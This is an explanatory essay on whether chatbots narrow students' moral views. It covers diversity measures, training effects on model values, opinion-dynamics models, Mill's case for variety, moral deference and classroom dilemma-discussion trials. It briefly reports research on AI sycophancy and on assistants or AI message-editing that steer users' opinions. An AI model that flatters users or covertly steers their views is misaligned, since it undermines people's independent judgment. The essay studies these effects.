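# Do language models narrow students' moral views? Value homogenization in moral education

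## What narrowing of moral views means and how to measure it

Value homogenization is a fall in the variety of moral views, or of moral reasons, across a population. It has become a question for moral education, which aims to develop students' ability to notice, reason about and act on moral questions. Students now use language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, to discuss ethical dilemmas, get moral advice and help write ethics assignments. If most students use a few similar models and absorb similar answers, they could end up thinking more alike than if they relied only on classmates, teachers, family and books.

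*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses the same term for a property of the models, whose answers may amplify some values and suppress others. This differs from a change in students' views, because a model's answers can strongly favor some values without changing any student's mind.

### One class, one dilemma

In a hypothetical course, 100 students discuss the same case. Mara finds out that a close friend copied half of an essay, and he will lose a scholarship if the university learns of it. In the first week, the students argue in seminar groups about whether she should report him. In the second week, they each go through the case again alone at home, all using the same chatbot. What could have become more alike among the students by the end?

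Most obviously, students' verdicts could converge. The spread of verdicts is how much students differ in what they judge right or wrong. Their reasons could also converge, with or without the verdicts. Suppose all 100 students now think Mara should report, but a fifth of them cite fairness to other students, a fifth the university's rules, a fifth Mara's own honesty, a fifth the friend's long-term good and a fifth public trust in degrees. Everyone has reached the same verdict, but for varied reasons. Alternatively, the class could stay evenly split while every student cites the same two considerations, loyalty and fairness, and they differ only in how they weigh them.

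A moral repertoire is the set of moral considerations that one student can recognise and use. Because it belongs to an individual, it can grow while the class becomes more uniform. For example, a student who had thought only about loyalty may learn four other considerations from the chatbot, and the rest of the class may learn the same four.

Growth of this kind is realistic. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, put 45 science and engineering undergraduates into group discussions with several model-driven participants, each built around a different ethical outlook, and reported gains in perspective-taking and ethical sensitivity. However, the researchers designed that system to supply disagreement, and a student who opens an ordinary chatbot doesn't get that.

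### Variance, entropy and the effective number of views

When students answer on a numerical scale, the usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. A class might rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong it would be for Mara to stay silent. If half answer 1 and half answer 7, the variance is 9. If they divide evenly among 3, 4 and 5, it is about 0.67. Variance reflects how far apart the answers are, but it is a poor guide to the number of views, since the polarised class holds two and the moderate class holds three.

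For positions that have no natural order, entropy does better. If p is the share of students who hold a given position, then

H = −Σ p ln p,

with the sum running over all the positions. H is zero when everyone holds the same one and highest when all are equally common. The trouble is that its units mean little to most readers. Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), put the problem to ecologists with two communities, one of eight equally common species and one of sixteen. Anyone would call the second twice as diverse, yet its entropy, in base-two logarithms, is 4 against 3. The remedy is to convert entropy into an effective number, e^H, which is the number of equally common positions that would produce the same entropy.

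Suppose Mara's case allows five positions (report at once, give the friend a week to own up, ask a tutor without naming him, stay silent but refuse to help him again, let it go) and that after the seminar 20 students hold each. Then H = ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and the effective number of views is 5. After the week with the chatbot, 60 students favour giving the friend a week and 10 hold each of the others. Now

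H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23,

and e^1.23 is about 3.4. All five positions still have supporters, so a simple count would register no change at all. The effective number registers the loss of about a third of the variety.

Perhaps each of these students could state and defend two of the five positions after the seminar, and can state four after the chatbot laid them out. A teacher marking essays would be right to conclude that the students understood the case better than before, and a researcher tallying verdicts would also be right to conclude that the range of verdicts in the class had narrowed.

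Jost gives a rule that puts the two observations into one equation. In ecology, the effective number of species in a typical community, multiplied by the effective number of distinct communities, equals the effective number of species in the whole region. Put students in the place of communities and moral considerations in the place of species:

variety within a student × variety between students = variety in the class.

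Suppose the 100 students start out in five groups of 20, and each student relies equally on two considerations that no other group uses. The class then uses 2 × 5 = 10 considerations. After the chatbot, every student relies equally on the same six, so the class uses 6 × 1 = 6. Each student now uses three times as many considerations, but the class has lost four of its ten, and the students no longer differ in which ones they use. The number of considerations per student and the number of distinct groups can change independently, so measuring only one doesn't show how the other changed.

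### Where these measures mislead

An effective number depends on how the researcher sorts the answers. Merging "stay silent but refuse to help" with "let it go" leaves the class with four positions, even though no student has changed their mind. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a context, and that those who measure it have to specify which differences matter. In moral education, these are presumably differences in verdicts and reasons, and wording is a bad proxy for either. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, found a similar problem with maths problems and essay feedback, where prompting models for more diversity mostly varied surface features and did not broaden the kinds of work the output required of students.

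Larger samples are more likely to include rare views, so a class of 25 will tend to look narrower than a class of 100 with the same mix of opinion. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used e^H to measure the variety of factual claims in models' output. To correct for sample size, they estimated how completely each sample covered the underlying range of claims, then trimmed the samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

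A shared shift in views can be mistaken for narrowing. If every student moves one point up the seven-point scale, the mean changes but the variance doesn't. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults wrote advice on three dilemmas in turn and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text instead. The conversations moved people's priorities towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, relative to the readers, and the difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

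To test whether people also became more alike, the researchers measured the distance between each person's profile of values and the average profile of everyone else in the same group. Straight after the conversation, that distance had not reliably fallen. One task later, it had fallen by about a quarter of its starting level relative to the readers, partly because the readers had drifted apart. The fall was in how pronounced people's priorities were, with no detectable convergence on which values came first. That null result is weak evidence because estimates of spread are noisier than estimates of means, and with 50 people in each group the study could reliably detect only changes of roughly a quarter of the initial spread.

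### What a dilemma discussion is

In a dilemma discussion, students argue about a case in which moral considerations conflict. *Ethical decision-making in academic contexts* (Jedličková, 2025) describes one well-documented version, the Konstanz Method, which the psychologist Georg Lind developed in the early 1990s. Students hear a short story about someone who must choose between two courses of action under time pressure. They vote on whether the person chose rightly, divide into two camps accordingly, and exchange arguments under a moderator. Afterwards they pick the best argument from the opposing side and vote again. The two votes directly measure the spread of verdicts before and after the discussion, and picking an opponent's best argument exercises the repertoire.

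Researchers seldom report how much moral verdicts vary within a class. They mostly use tests that score one student at a time. In Lind's Moral Competence Test, people read two stories and rate six arguments for and six against the decision made in each. Scores go up to 100 and are higher for people who judge the arguments by the same standard whether or not they agree with the conclusion. The Defining Issues Test scores people on which considerations they rank as most important. A class's average on either test could rise whether its students' verdicts became more varied, became more alike or stayed the same.

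### How training shapes a model's moral answers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that such prediction already pulls text towards the typical. Developers then train the model further, usually by having it imitate example answers and then adjusting it towards the answers that human raters prefer when they compare several.

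Training on human ratings could narrow a model's moral answers. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer "report the friend" and 40 per cent prefer "talk to him first". A model trained only to maximise its expected rating will give the majority's answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses a similar case to show that training needs a correcting term if the model's answers are to match the raters' split. Standard methods reduce this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from the starting model.

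Ratings may not be the main influence, however. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on contested questions through training and found that most of these stances came from the example answers used in training. Later training on standard rating data changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Imitation can itself exaggerate the majority's views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on survey answers from two social groups, mixed in proportions from 0 to 100 per cent. Under all five training sequences, the models' answers to questions covered in training favoured the larger group more than the data did. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers back close to the proportions in the data. Companies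 also write rules for how their models should behave, such as the formal framework described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

### The four links in the argument

The worry that models narrow students' moral views needs four things to be true.

1. Use: students take moral questions to models.
2. Range: the models' answers cover a narrow range.
3. Uptake: students adopt what they read, as verdicts or as reasons.
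4. Accumulation: the effects last, and they add up across students.

Surveys and usage records bear on use. They can establish how often students ask, and much less about what students do with the answers.

To test range, researchers put the same moral question to one model many times, or to many models, and measure how varied the answers are, often as entropy. In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, replies from the same model to different people averaged 0.88 to 0.90 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, against 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages those people wrote. Differences in length probably explain some of that gap, and every conversation began with the same scripted question. Range can also change over time. Wright and colleagues found that the factual claims in models' output had become more varied over three years, though every system's output was still less varied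 than the results of an ordinary web search.

Measuring uptake requires experiments that randomly assign people to use a model or not. Rahman and colleagues found that people's written advice resembled the messages they had received from a model more than it resembled messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. Yet the advice did not become detectably more alike across people, so students can evidently adopt ideas from a model without converging with one another.

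*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote metaphors with AI. The range of metaphors narrowed when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording. If the same is true of moral writing, students' views are more likely to narrow when they ask a chatbot what to think about Mara than when they ask it to tidy a paragraph.

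The size of the problem depends on whether the effect accumulates. Suppose again that a class has 20 students in each of five positions. Half the class consults the chatbot, and a fifth of those students adopt the position it favours, whatever they thought before. One round reduces the effective number of views from 5 to 4.9, too small a change for any classroom study to detect. After ten rounds, the number falls to about 2.7 if the chatbot favours the same position each time and no students drift back. If students return to their original views between rounds, the number never falls below 4.9.

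No study found so far has followed students over years and measured the spread of their moral views, so the closest evidence on whether narrowing builds up over time comes from creative work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI help improved each person's stories or ideas, as judged by raters, but made the whole set more alike. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that collective variety declines as a larger share of a population uses AI help. These studies measure what people produce on a task, whereas a student's moral views can change afterward, for example in an argument with a friend. A fair test would also need a comparison group, since classes that don't use chatbots may converge too, on the views of a persuasive teacher or a popular classmate.

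## Theory: when a shared adviser narrows views, and when that is a loss

A shared adviser is a source of moral advice, or a set of nearly identical sources, that many people consult. Whether it narrows their views depends on how far each conversation moves them, what pulls them back afterwards, and whether everyone gets the same advice. A few lines of algebra show how these factors combine. Whether the narrowing is a loss is a separate question that philosophers debated long before chatbots existed.

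### The averaging model

Let x be a student's view on a numerical scale, such as the 1-to-7 rating of how wrong Mara's silence would be. Let m be the adviser's view on the same scale. Suppose each conversation moves the student a fraction w of the way from x to m:

new x = x + w(m − x) = (1 − w)x + wm.

The term wm is the same for every student, so it does not affect the differences between them. The other term multiplies every difference by 1 − w. Because variance is based on squared differences, each conversation multiplies it by (1 − w)², and after n conversations it is (1 − w)^(2n) times its original value.

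With w = 0.05, a student who disagrees with the chatbot by two points moves a tenth of a point in the first conversation. That shift is hardly noticeable, but after ten conversations only 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, of the variance in the class's views remains. A standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.5 points would fall to 0.9. With w = 0.01, 82 per cent of the variance would remain. The chatbot's own view affects where the class ends up but not how much its views narrow, so a chatbot with eccentric opinions narrows them as much as one with middling opinions.

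The model assumes that every student moves by the same fraction. If some students don't listen, a shared adviser can widen the spread. Suppose everyone in the class rates Mara's silence at 6, the chatbot's view is 2, and half the class ignores the chatbot. The other half drifts towards 2, and the variance of the class's ratings rises from 0 towards 4.

Averaging also suits a rating scale better than a choice between positions. Suppose 20 students hold each of the five positions on Mara's case, and each conversation gives every student a 5 per cent chance of switching permanently to the chatbot's position. After ten conversations, about 52 students hold that position and 12 hold each of the others. The effective number of views has fallen by 22 per cent, from 5 to 3.9, whereas variance on the rating scale fell by 64 per cent. A figure for lost variety therefore means little unless the reader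 knows which measure was used.

Students also have families, friends and temperaments that draw them back to where they began. Add a pull r towards the starting view x₀:

new x = x + w(m − x) + r(x₀ − x).

A student's view stops moving when the pull toward the adviser's view m, of strength w, balances the pull back toward the student's starting view x₀, of strength r. This happens at (wm + rx₀)/(w + r), and further conversations make no difference. The distance between two students shrinks to r/(w + r) of what it was at the start, so the variance settles at (r/(w + r))² of its original value. A quarter of the variance remains if the pulls are equal, and 56 per cent remains if the pull back is three times as strong.

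*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) traces the first version to DeGroot's 1974 model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' beliefs and a connected network reaches consensus. In the second version, Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 model, each person has a lasting attachment to their initial opinion, so disagreement persists. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes the initial opinion as private and the changing opinion as expressed. This distinction matters in schools because a student may write what the chatbot suggested without changing their own belief.

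For young people, the least convincing assumption is the attachment to a fixed starting point. A fifteen-year-old's starting view is still forming, partly under the influence of older people who may have used the same adviser. If each cohort began with only the spread that the previous one ended with, the share of the original spread remaining would fall from 56 per cent after one cohort to 18 per cent after three. This calculation leaves out sources of new disagreement, such as migration, new events and adolescent contrariness, so it is better read as a warning about the assumption than as a forecast.

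### Agreeable advisers and rival advisers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. For a fully sycophantic adviser, m is whatever the student already thinks, so m − x is zero and the shrinkage disappears. Two common complaints about chatbots are that they make everyone think alike and that they tell everyone what they want to hear. A chatbot can do some of both, but the more it does of one, the less it does of the other.

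An agreeable adviser causes a different loss. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the values that suit a person's circumstances keep changing, and the person learns from experience. A personal assistant keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls them towards that estimate. Because the estimate is out of date, the assistant pulls the person towards their past values. This multiplies the lag between the person's values and those that suit their circumstances by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of the pull and λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its estimate. Both are 0.1 in the paper's default settings, so the lag doubles.

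For a student, this would be a chatbot that remembers what she thought at fifteen and keeps repeating it to her. Her class's views would stay as varied as before, but she would find it harder to change her mind, which is much of what moral education is for. The model does assume that one set of values is best for the circumstances, which makes falling behind bad by definition. Tomašev and colleagues say this should not be read as an ethical claim, and they note that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

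Suppose three chatbots hold the views 3, 4 and 5, equal numbers of students use each, and nothing pulls the students back. If every student sticks to one chatbot, the variance of the class's views ends up at about 0.67, the same as that of the chatbots. If students switch between the three at random, the advice each one hears averages out to 4 in the long run, and with w = 0.05 the variance settles at about 0.02. Competition between chatbots therefore preserves a spread of verdicts only if different students stick to different ones. Students who switch may still gain from hearing three sets of reasons.

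### Differences within classes and between them

The total variance in students' views across a country is the average variance within classes plus the variance of the class averages. Suppose half of all classes average 3 on the question about Mara's silence and half average 5, with a variance of 2 within each class. The class averages then have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3.

Teachers and classmates mostly make views within a class more similar. If discussion moves every student halfway to the average of their own class, the variance within classes falls from 2 to 0.5 and the variance between classes stays at 1, for a total of 1.5. More discussion can't bring the total below 1. If a chatbot that every school uses instead moves every student halfway to one view, the variance within classes also falls to 0.5, but the variance between classes falls to 0.25. The total is then 0.75,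 and it approaches zero with continued use.

A researcher who studied a single class would see the same fall from 2 to 0.5 in both cases. The researcher would need to study many classes to separate the effect of a shared adviser from the ordinary effect of spending a year with the same classmates.

Tomašev and colleagues find a similar contrast for two groups whose circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1. Strong social ties between the groups draw both to the middle, which is a poor fit for either. Without such ties, each group stays where it is, unless its assistants also follow a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. If those values are neutral between the groups and an assistant weighs them equally with the user's own, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 at the paper's default settings, even if no member of one ever meets a member of the other. The formula r/(w + r) applies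 here too, with experience of one's own circumstances replacing the pull back.

An AI can also rewrite the messages classmates send one another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model to this case. In the model, the AI shifts each message part of the way towards its own neutral point before others read it, so it acts like an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

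Suppose a student gives 30 per cent of the weight to their starting view and 70 per cent to the class's messages, and the AI's editing moves each message a tenth of the way to the neutral point. Under these equations, the editing doesn't change the variance within a class, because everyone in the class reads the same edited messages. But each class's average moves 19 per cent of the way to the neutral point, so the variance between classes falls by about a third. The averages move nearly twice as far as any single edit because students respond to edited messages, and the AI then edits their responses. In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues on a real Twitter network, using edits estimated from an actual model, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the initial bias.

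A shared chatbot may influence like-minded classes the most. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, ran 50,000 simulated group discussions of controversial statements. A model instructed to be neutral shifted the average rating on a five-point scale by 0.123 points in like-minded groups and 0.069 in mixed ones. They suggest this is probably because similar people talk one another into stronger views, which a neutral voice tempers. If real classes behave this way, a neutral chatbot would pull the most one-sided classes towards the middle and make classes more alike. But language models played all the people in these discussions, and the study compared average ratings, not the spread of ratings.

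### The linguistic monoculture model

Researchers have worked out this kind of algebra most fully for writing style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents a writer's style as probabilities over linguistic features, such as word choices and sentence constructions. Each writer has a fixed preferred style, and each use of the language model moves the writer's current style part of the way towards a mixture of that preferred style and the model's style. The model's weight in this mixture, c, is the writer's conformity.

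They compare three arrangements. In the simplest, everyone uses one model whose style never changes. If all authors have the same c, the distances between their styles settle at 1 − c times the distances between their preferred styles, which leaves (1 − c)² of the squared spread. The averaging model with a pull back gives the same result, with c = w/(w + r).

In the second arrangement, the developer keeps retraining the shared model on what the authors write. With equal conformity, the authors end up exactly as far apart as in the first arrangement, so retraining does not compound the narrowing. It changes only the style they gather around, which is now a weighted average of their own preferred styles instead of the style the model started with.

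The third arrangement gives each author a personal model, which learns partly from that author and partly from everyone. If ρ is the share it learns from its own author, distances settle at (1 − c)/(1 − ρc) of the original. With c = 0.5, a shared model leaves 25 per cent of the squared spread, a personal model with ρ = 2/3 leaves 56 per cent, and a personal model that learns only from its own author leaves all of it. In simulations with 100 authors, whose conformity varied, the researchers' measure of diversity tripled as ρ rose from 0 to 1.

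Thejaswi and colleagues explain why authors who prefer their own style might still conform, by letting each author choose c. An author gains by being easy to read and by standing apart from other authors, and loses by straying from the preferred style. Moving towards the norm also makes every other author less distinctive, but authors ignore this effect when choosing. If the weight on legibility is 3 and the other two weights are 1, each author chooses c = 2/3, although c = 1/2 would be best for the group. The group then has less than half the diversity it would have at c = 1/2. A student faces a similar choice when deciding whether to hand in the answer that a marker will find sensible. If the student does so, classmates lose a dissenting view to argue with.

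The researchers limit their claims to style and set aside convergence in content, reasoning and perspective. Their model leaves out a lot when applied to morals. A writer can use a construction 40 per cent of the time, but Mara has no such middle option when deciding whether to report her friend. Style drifts without argument, whereas a student may reject a moral claim after hearing a bad reason for it or fully accept it after hearing a good one, so no constant fraction describes the change. The model also keeps the preferred style fixed, while moral education exists partly to change students' initial views. Finally, a shared language convention is often just convenient, but a moral mistake shared by a whole population usually harms someone.

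### When models learn from the people they advise

Retraining doesn't narrow the range of styles because every author keeps returning to a fixed preference. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and reaches a much more pessimistic result. It hypothesizes that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced, until a population settles on a false belief that new evidence can't shift.

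In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes their own noisy measurement, the people hear the AI's current estimate, and the AI revises its estimate using theirs. The people don't talk to each other. The AI gives each person's report a weight a, and each person gives the AI's report a weight h, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own evidence. Each person mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence. Because that estimate already includes what the person told the AI earlier, they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, and their next report passes this overconfidence back to the AI.

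Each trip around this loop multiplies the recycled evidence by (N − 1)ah. If the product is below 1, old evidence fades relative to new measurements, and everyone reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so chance errors from the first few rounds outweigh everything people learn later. In the model, the group then has probability 1 of becoming certain of a wrong number. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in each direction are enough to reach the threshold.

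But this result depends heavily on how the AI combines people's reports. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI averages the reports, giving each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product is h. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. A nervous first-year student may trust a fluent chatbot to that degree, but this is a much stronger assumption than a weight of 0.1.

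The team also ran simulations in which 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that had formed its opinion from theirs. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the same language model played both the agents and the authority, and the agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority.

Logs from about 167,000 real chatbot users gave mixed results. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates the researchers could examine, but when they followed the heaviest users individually, the effect on their main measure fell just short of statistical significance. The subjects people type about are also weak evidence of what they believe.

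Applying the model to morals requires counterparts to the unknown number and the private measurements. Personal experience might serve as the measurements. For example, a student who once lost a prize to a cheat has evidence that the chatbot lacks. In the mathematical model, everyone also ends up agreeing when the product is *below* 1, but on the right number. Both learning and lock-in shrink the spread of views, so we can't tell from the spread alone whether a population has lost anything.

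### Mill's case for variety

The classic argument that narrower views are a loss comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that a silenced opinion may be true, and that people who are sure it is false assume they can't be wrong. More often, he thought, the unpopular opinion contains a part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if the popular opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it contested come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually stop understanding what it means. This last argument applies even to an adviser that is always right.

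Mill also set a demanding standard for teaching. He thought students had to hear opposing arguments from people who believed them and would defend them in earnest, not just from teachers who put the arguments in their own words and added refutations. A chatbot that sets out five positions on Mara's case can enlarge a student's moral repertoire, but it doesn't put the student in contact with people who hold the other four.

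Mill's remarks on schooling come closest to the worry about a shared adviser. A general state education, Mill wrote, is "a mere contrivance for molding people to be exactly like one another". If the state ran schools at all, he thought they should be "one among many competing experiments". In the terms used above, he was defending the variance between classes. He was objecting to a government with power over children's schooling, whereas a student can close a chatbot or ask it for the other side. But he also thought the danger grew as schooling became more effective, and by that reasoning a wiser and more persuasive chatbot would threaten variety more than a clumsy one.

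A more recent argument for variety is that it makes groups more accurate. Tomašev and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem, according to which a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If every student moves halfway to the class average, their average squared error and the variance fall by the same amount, so the group's error doesn't change. A shared adviser makes the group more or less accurate only by moving the average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to regret narrowing as such. Mill's argument doesn't depend on it, because he was concerned with what happens later, when the average turns out to be wrong and nobody is left who thinks differently.

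### Convergence as moral progress

Some convergence is moral progress. Qiu and colleagues name slavery and racism as harmful beliefs that a population might converge on, but today's agreement that slavery is wrong is also a convergence, and few people regret the loss of disagreement. No sensible teacher would try to preserve support for slavery in a class just to keep its views diverse. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by their number and importance. He only wanted teachers to find some substitute for the missing opponents, so that learners would still be aware of the difficulties of the question.

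The case for a shared adviser is strongest where local opinion is cruel. Suppose pupils, parents and most teachers at a school agree that a gay boy deserves to be bullied. Moral views there differ sharply from those at other schools, and the boy would be better off if they differed less. His classmates may never encounter the view that the bullying is wrong except from a chatbot. In that case, the chatbot adds to the variety of opinion inside the school while making schools more alike. It matters more to the boy that his classmates stop than that they fully understand why they should.

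Defenders of variety can reply that agreement reached through reasons is better evidence than agreement copied from one source, and easier to correct. If 100 people estimate something independently, their errors tend to cancel, and the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. If all 100 copy the same source, their agreement is no better evidence than a single opinion. As for correction, people who opposed slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it needed a way to reach a verdict that didn't depend on what the neighbours thought. A population that takes its verdicts from one adviser will pick up that adviser's mistakes along with its insights, and will have few ways to tell them apart.

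This reply is right about the danger but draws too sharp a distinction. Most people who think slavery is wrong learned it at home or at school and have never worked through an argument for that view, and nobody thinks less of their agreement because of it. A better test is whether a person would keep the view if its source reversed position. Someone who would start defending slavery because the chatbot did has only inherited a verdict, while someone who would conclude that the chatbot had broken holds the view as their own, wherever it first came from. Chatbots usually give reasons along with verdicts, so a transcript can't show which kind of person the user is.

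### Deference and understanding

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, not because one sees the reasons for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, contrast this with weighing an adviser's reasons, which one can do even if one distrusts the adviser. They add that people often do a bit of both. Hardly anyone objects to taking a physicist's word about the phases of matter, but many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so, and philosophers disagree about why.

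Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony* (2013), sets out possible explanations of why trusting testimony on moral matters might be wrong. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Trusting testimony may instead damage a person's character, or take the place of something better, which she calls moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argued that adults have strong reasons to seek this understanding and not to defer, even to an expert. On her account, people understand a moral matter when they can explain why something is right or wrong, follow someone else's explanation of it and reach their own verdict.

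Suppose a reliable chatbot tells two students that Mara should report her friend for copying, because the friend is competing for scholarship money with people who did their own work. One student understands this reason, while the other just takes the chatbot's word. In the next case, no scholarship is at stake, and the friend copied from notes that the two of them had written together. The student who understood the reason can work out whether the verdict still holds, but the other has to ask the chatbot again. If a whole population of students takes the chatbot's word in this way, they all come to depend on one source.

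Deference to moral testimony also has defenders. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. A student can accept a verdict first and work out the reasons later. Other defenders argue that deference lowers the risk of doing wrong and can do justice to people who have been unfairly disbelieved. A student who has never encountered racism may do well to take a classmate's word that a remark was racist before being able to explain why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* takes the middle position that speaker and hearer can produce understanding if they work at it together. Such cooperation resembles a long, questioning conversation with a chatbot more than a request for a verdict.

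In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's account of understanding is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters. If Sliwa is right, a student who has been betrayed may understand something about loyalty that no list of reasons contains. The chatbot can't supply that understanding, whether or not the student defers to it.

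The case for deference is strongest when somebody has to act soon and a mistake would harm other people. A class exercise about the fictional Mara puts nobody's scholarship at risk. It is meant to build abilities that students can use when something is at stake. A correct verdict that a student can't explain is worth about as much there as a copied answer in mathematics. Hills's argument is therefore stronger against deference in moral education than against deference in general.

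Deference and narrowing can still occur separately. If students all defer to their own grandparents, their views remain as varied as their grandparents' views. And every student in the country could test the chatbot's reasons about Mara and find them good, without deferring, yet miss whatever the chatbot left out. If it never mentions what losing the scholarship would do to the friend's younger sisters, 100 students who perfectly understand its six considerations may never mention it either. Thinking harder about those six is unlikely to produce the seventh, but a classmate who grew up supported by someone else's scholarship might raise it early in a discussion.

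## Classroom trials of dilemma discussion without AI

Researchers have tested dilemma discussion in classrooms for about half a century, and their trials provide a human baseline for judging chatbots. Discussion generally improves students' moral reasoning, but there is far less evidence on whether students end up agreeing with one another.

### Kohlberg's stages and the "+1" practice

Many of these trials build on the theory of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral reasoning develops through six stages in a fixed order. At the first two stages, Mara would think about punishment or what her friend might do for her in return. At Stage 3 she would ask what a good friend does, and at Stage 4 what would happen to the university if people ignored its rules. At Stages 5 and 6 she would consider the rights that the rules protect and the principles that everyone could accept.

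Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons students give for a moral choice, whichever choice they make. At Stage 3, Mara could stay silent out of loyalty, or report her friend because a decent student would. A class could therefore move from Stage 3 to Stage 4 without anyone changing sides. But in Kohlberg's theory everyone develops through the same stages in the same order. A programme that brought every student to the same high stage would be a great success by his standards, and it would also make their reasons more alike in kind.

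In 1975, Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg published classroom trials of dilemma discussion. Educators drew from this line of research the "+1" practice of exposing students to reasoning one stage above their own, so that the conflict between the two would move them towards the higher stage. Berkowitz (1981), in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, re-examined the experiments behind this practice and found much weaker support than the teaching literature implied.

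Elliot Turiel ran the earliest of these experiments in 1966 and concluded that only arguments one stage above a person's own produced change. Yet the people who heard those arguments hardly advanced. They did better than the comparison group mainly because that group had regressed. In a 1973 experiment by Keasey, people who heard these "+1" arguments had an advantage a day later, but it had disappeared after two weeks. Both experiments used a single session, which Berkowitz thought was far too little to move anyone up a stage.

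In James Rest's studies, half the participants understood reasoning one stage above their own almost perfectly, and the other half didn't understand it at all. Most of those who understood it already reasoned that way some of the time. Yet textbooks also cited these studies as proof that adolescents understand the next stage up and like it best. Participants preferred the highest stage on offer, whatever their own, and wording may explain part of that preference. When Moran and Joniak wrote the lower-stage arguments in more elaborate language, people preferred those. Teachers might remember this when students are impressed by a fluent argument, whether a classmate or a chatbot wrote it.

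In practice, teachers hardly used "+1" arguments. In the published excerpts from Blatt's discussions, Berkowitz found that Blatt pointed out contradictions, repeated students' claims in exaggerated form and raised awkward considerations, but seldom argued from a higher stage. Middle-class children in the Blatt and Kohlberg trials gained almost as much without a discussion leader as with one.

The mix of students seems to have mattered more. In a 1977 study by Colby and colleagues, classes with students at a range of stages were more likely to advance than uniform ones. Berkowitz and two colleagues then paired undergraduates for five unsupervised discussions over about two months. The students who gained most had a partner about a third of a stage above them, for example a pure Stage 3 reasoner paired with someone who mostly used Stage 3 but drew on Stage 4 at least a fifth of the time. Students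 gained less when their partner was at their own level or at least two-thirds of a stage ahead.

If that is right, moral education draws on variety among students, though it might also reduce it. An influence that made students' reasoning more alike before they came to class would leave them with less to learn from one another. The finding is about stages of reasoning, though, and students at different stages can still all agree about Mara.

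Whether discussion makes students' reasoning more alike depends on whether the more advanced student also gains. Suppose one partner starts at Stage 3 and the other a third of a stage higher. If only the lower partner gains a third of a stage, the pair's average rises and the difference between them disappears, but if both gain that much, the difference stays the same. Berkowitz cited research on logical tasks in which the more advanced child also gained, and noted that research on moral discussion had not yet shown this.

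### How the Defining Issues Test is scored

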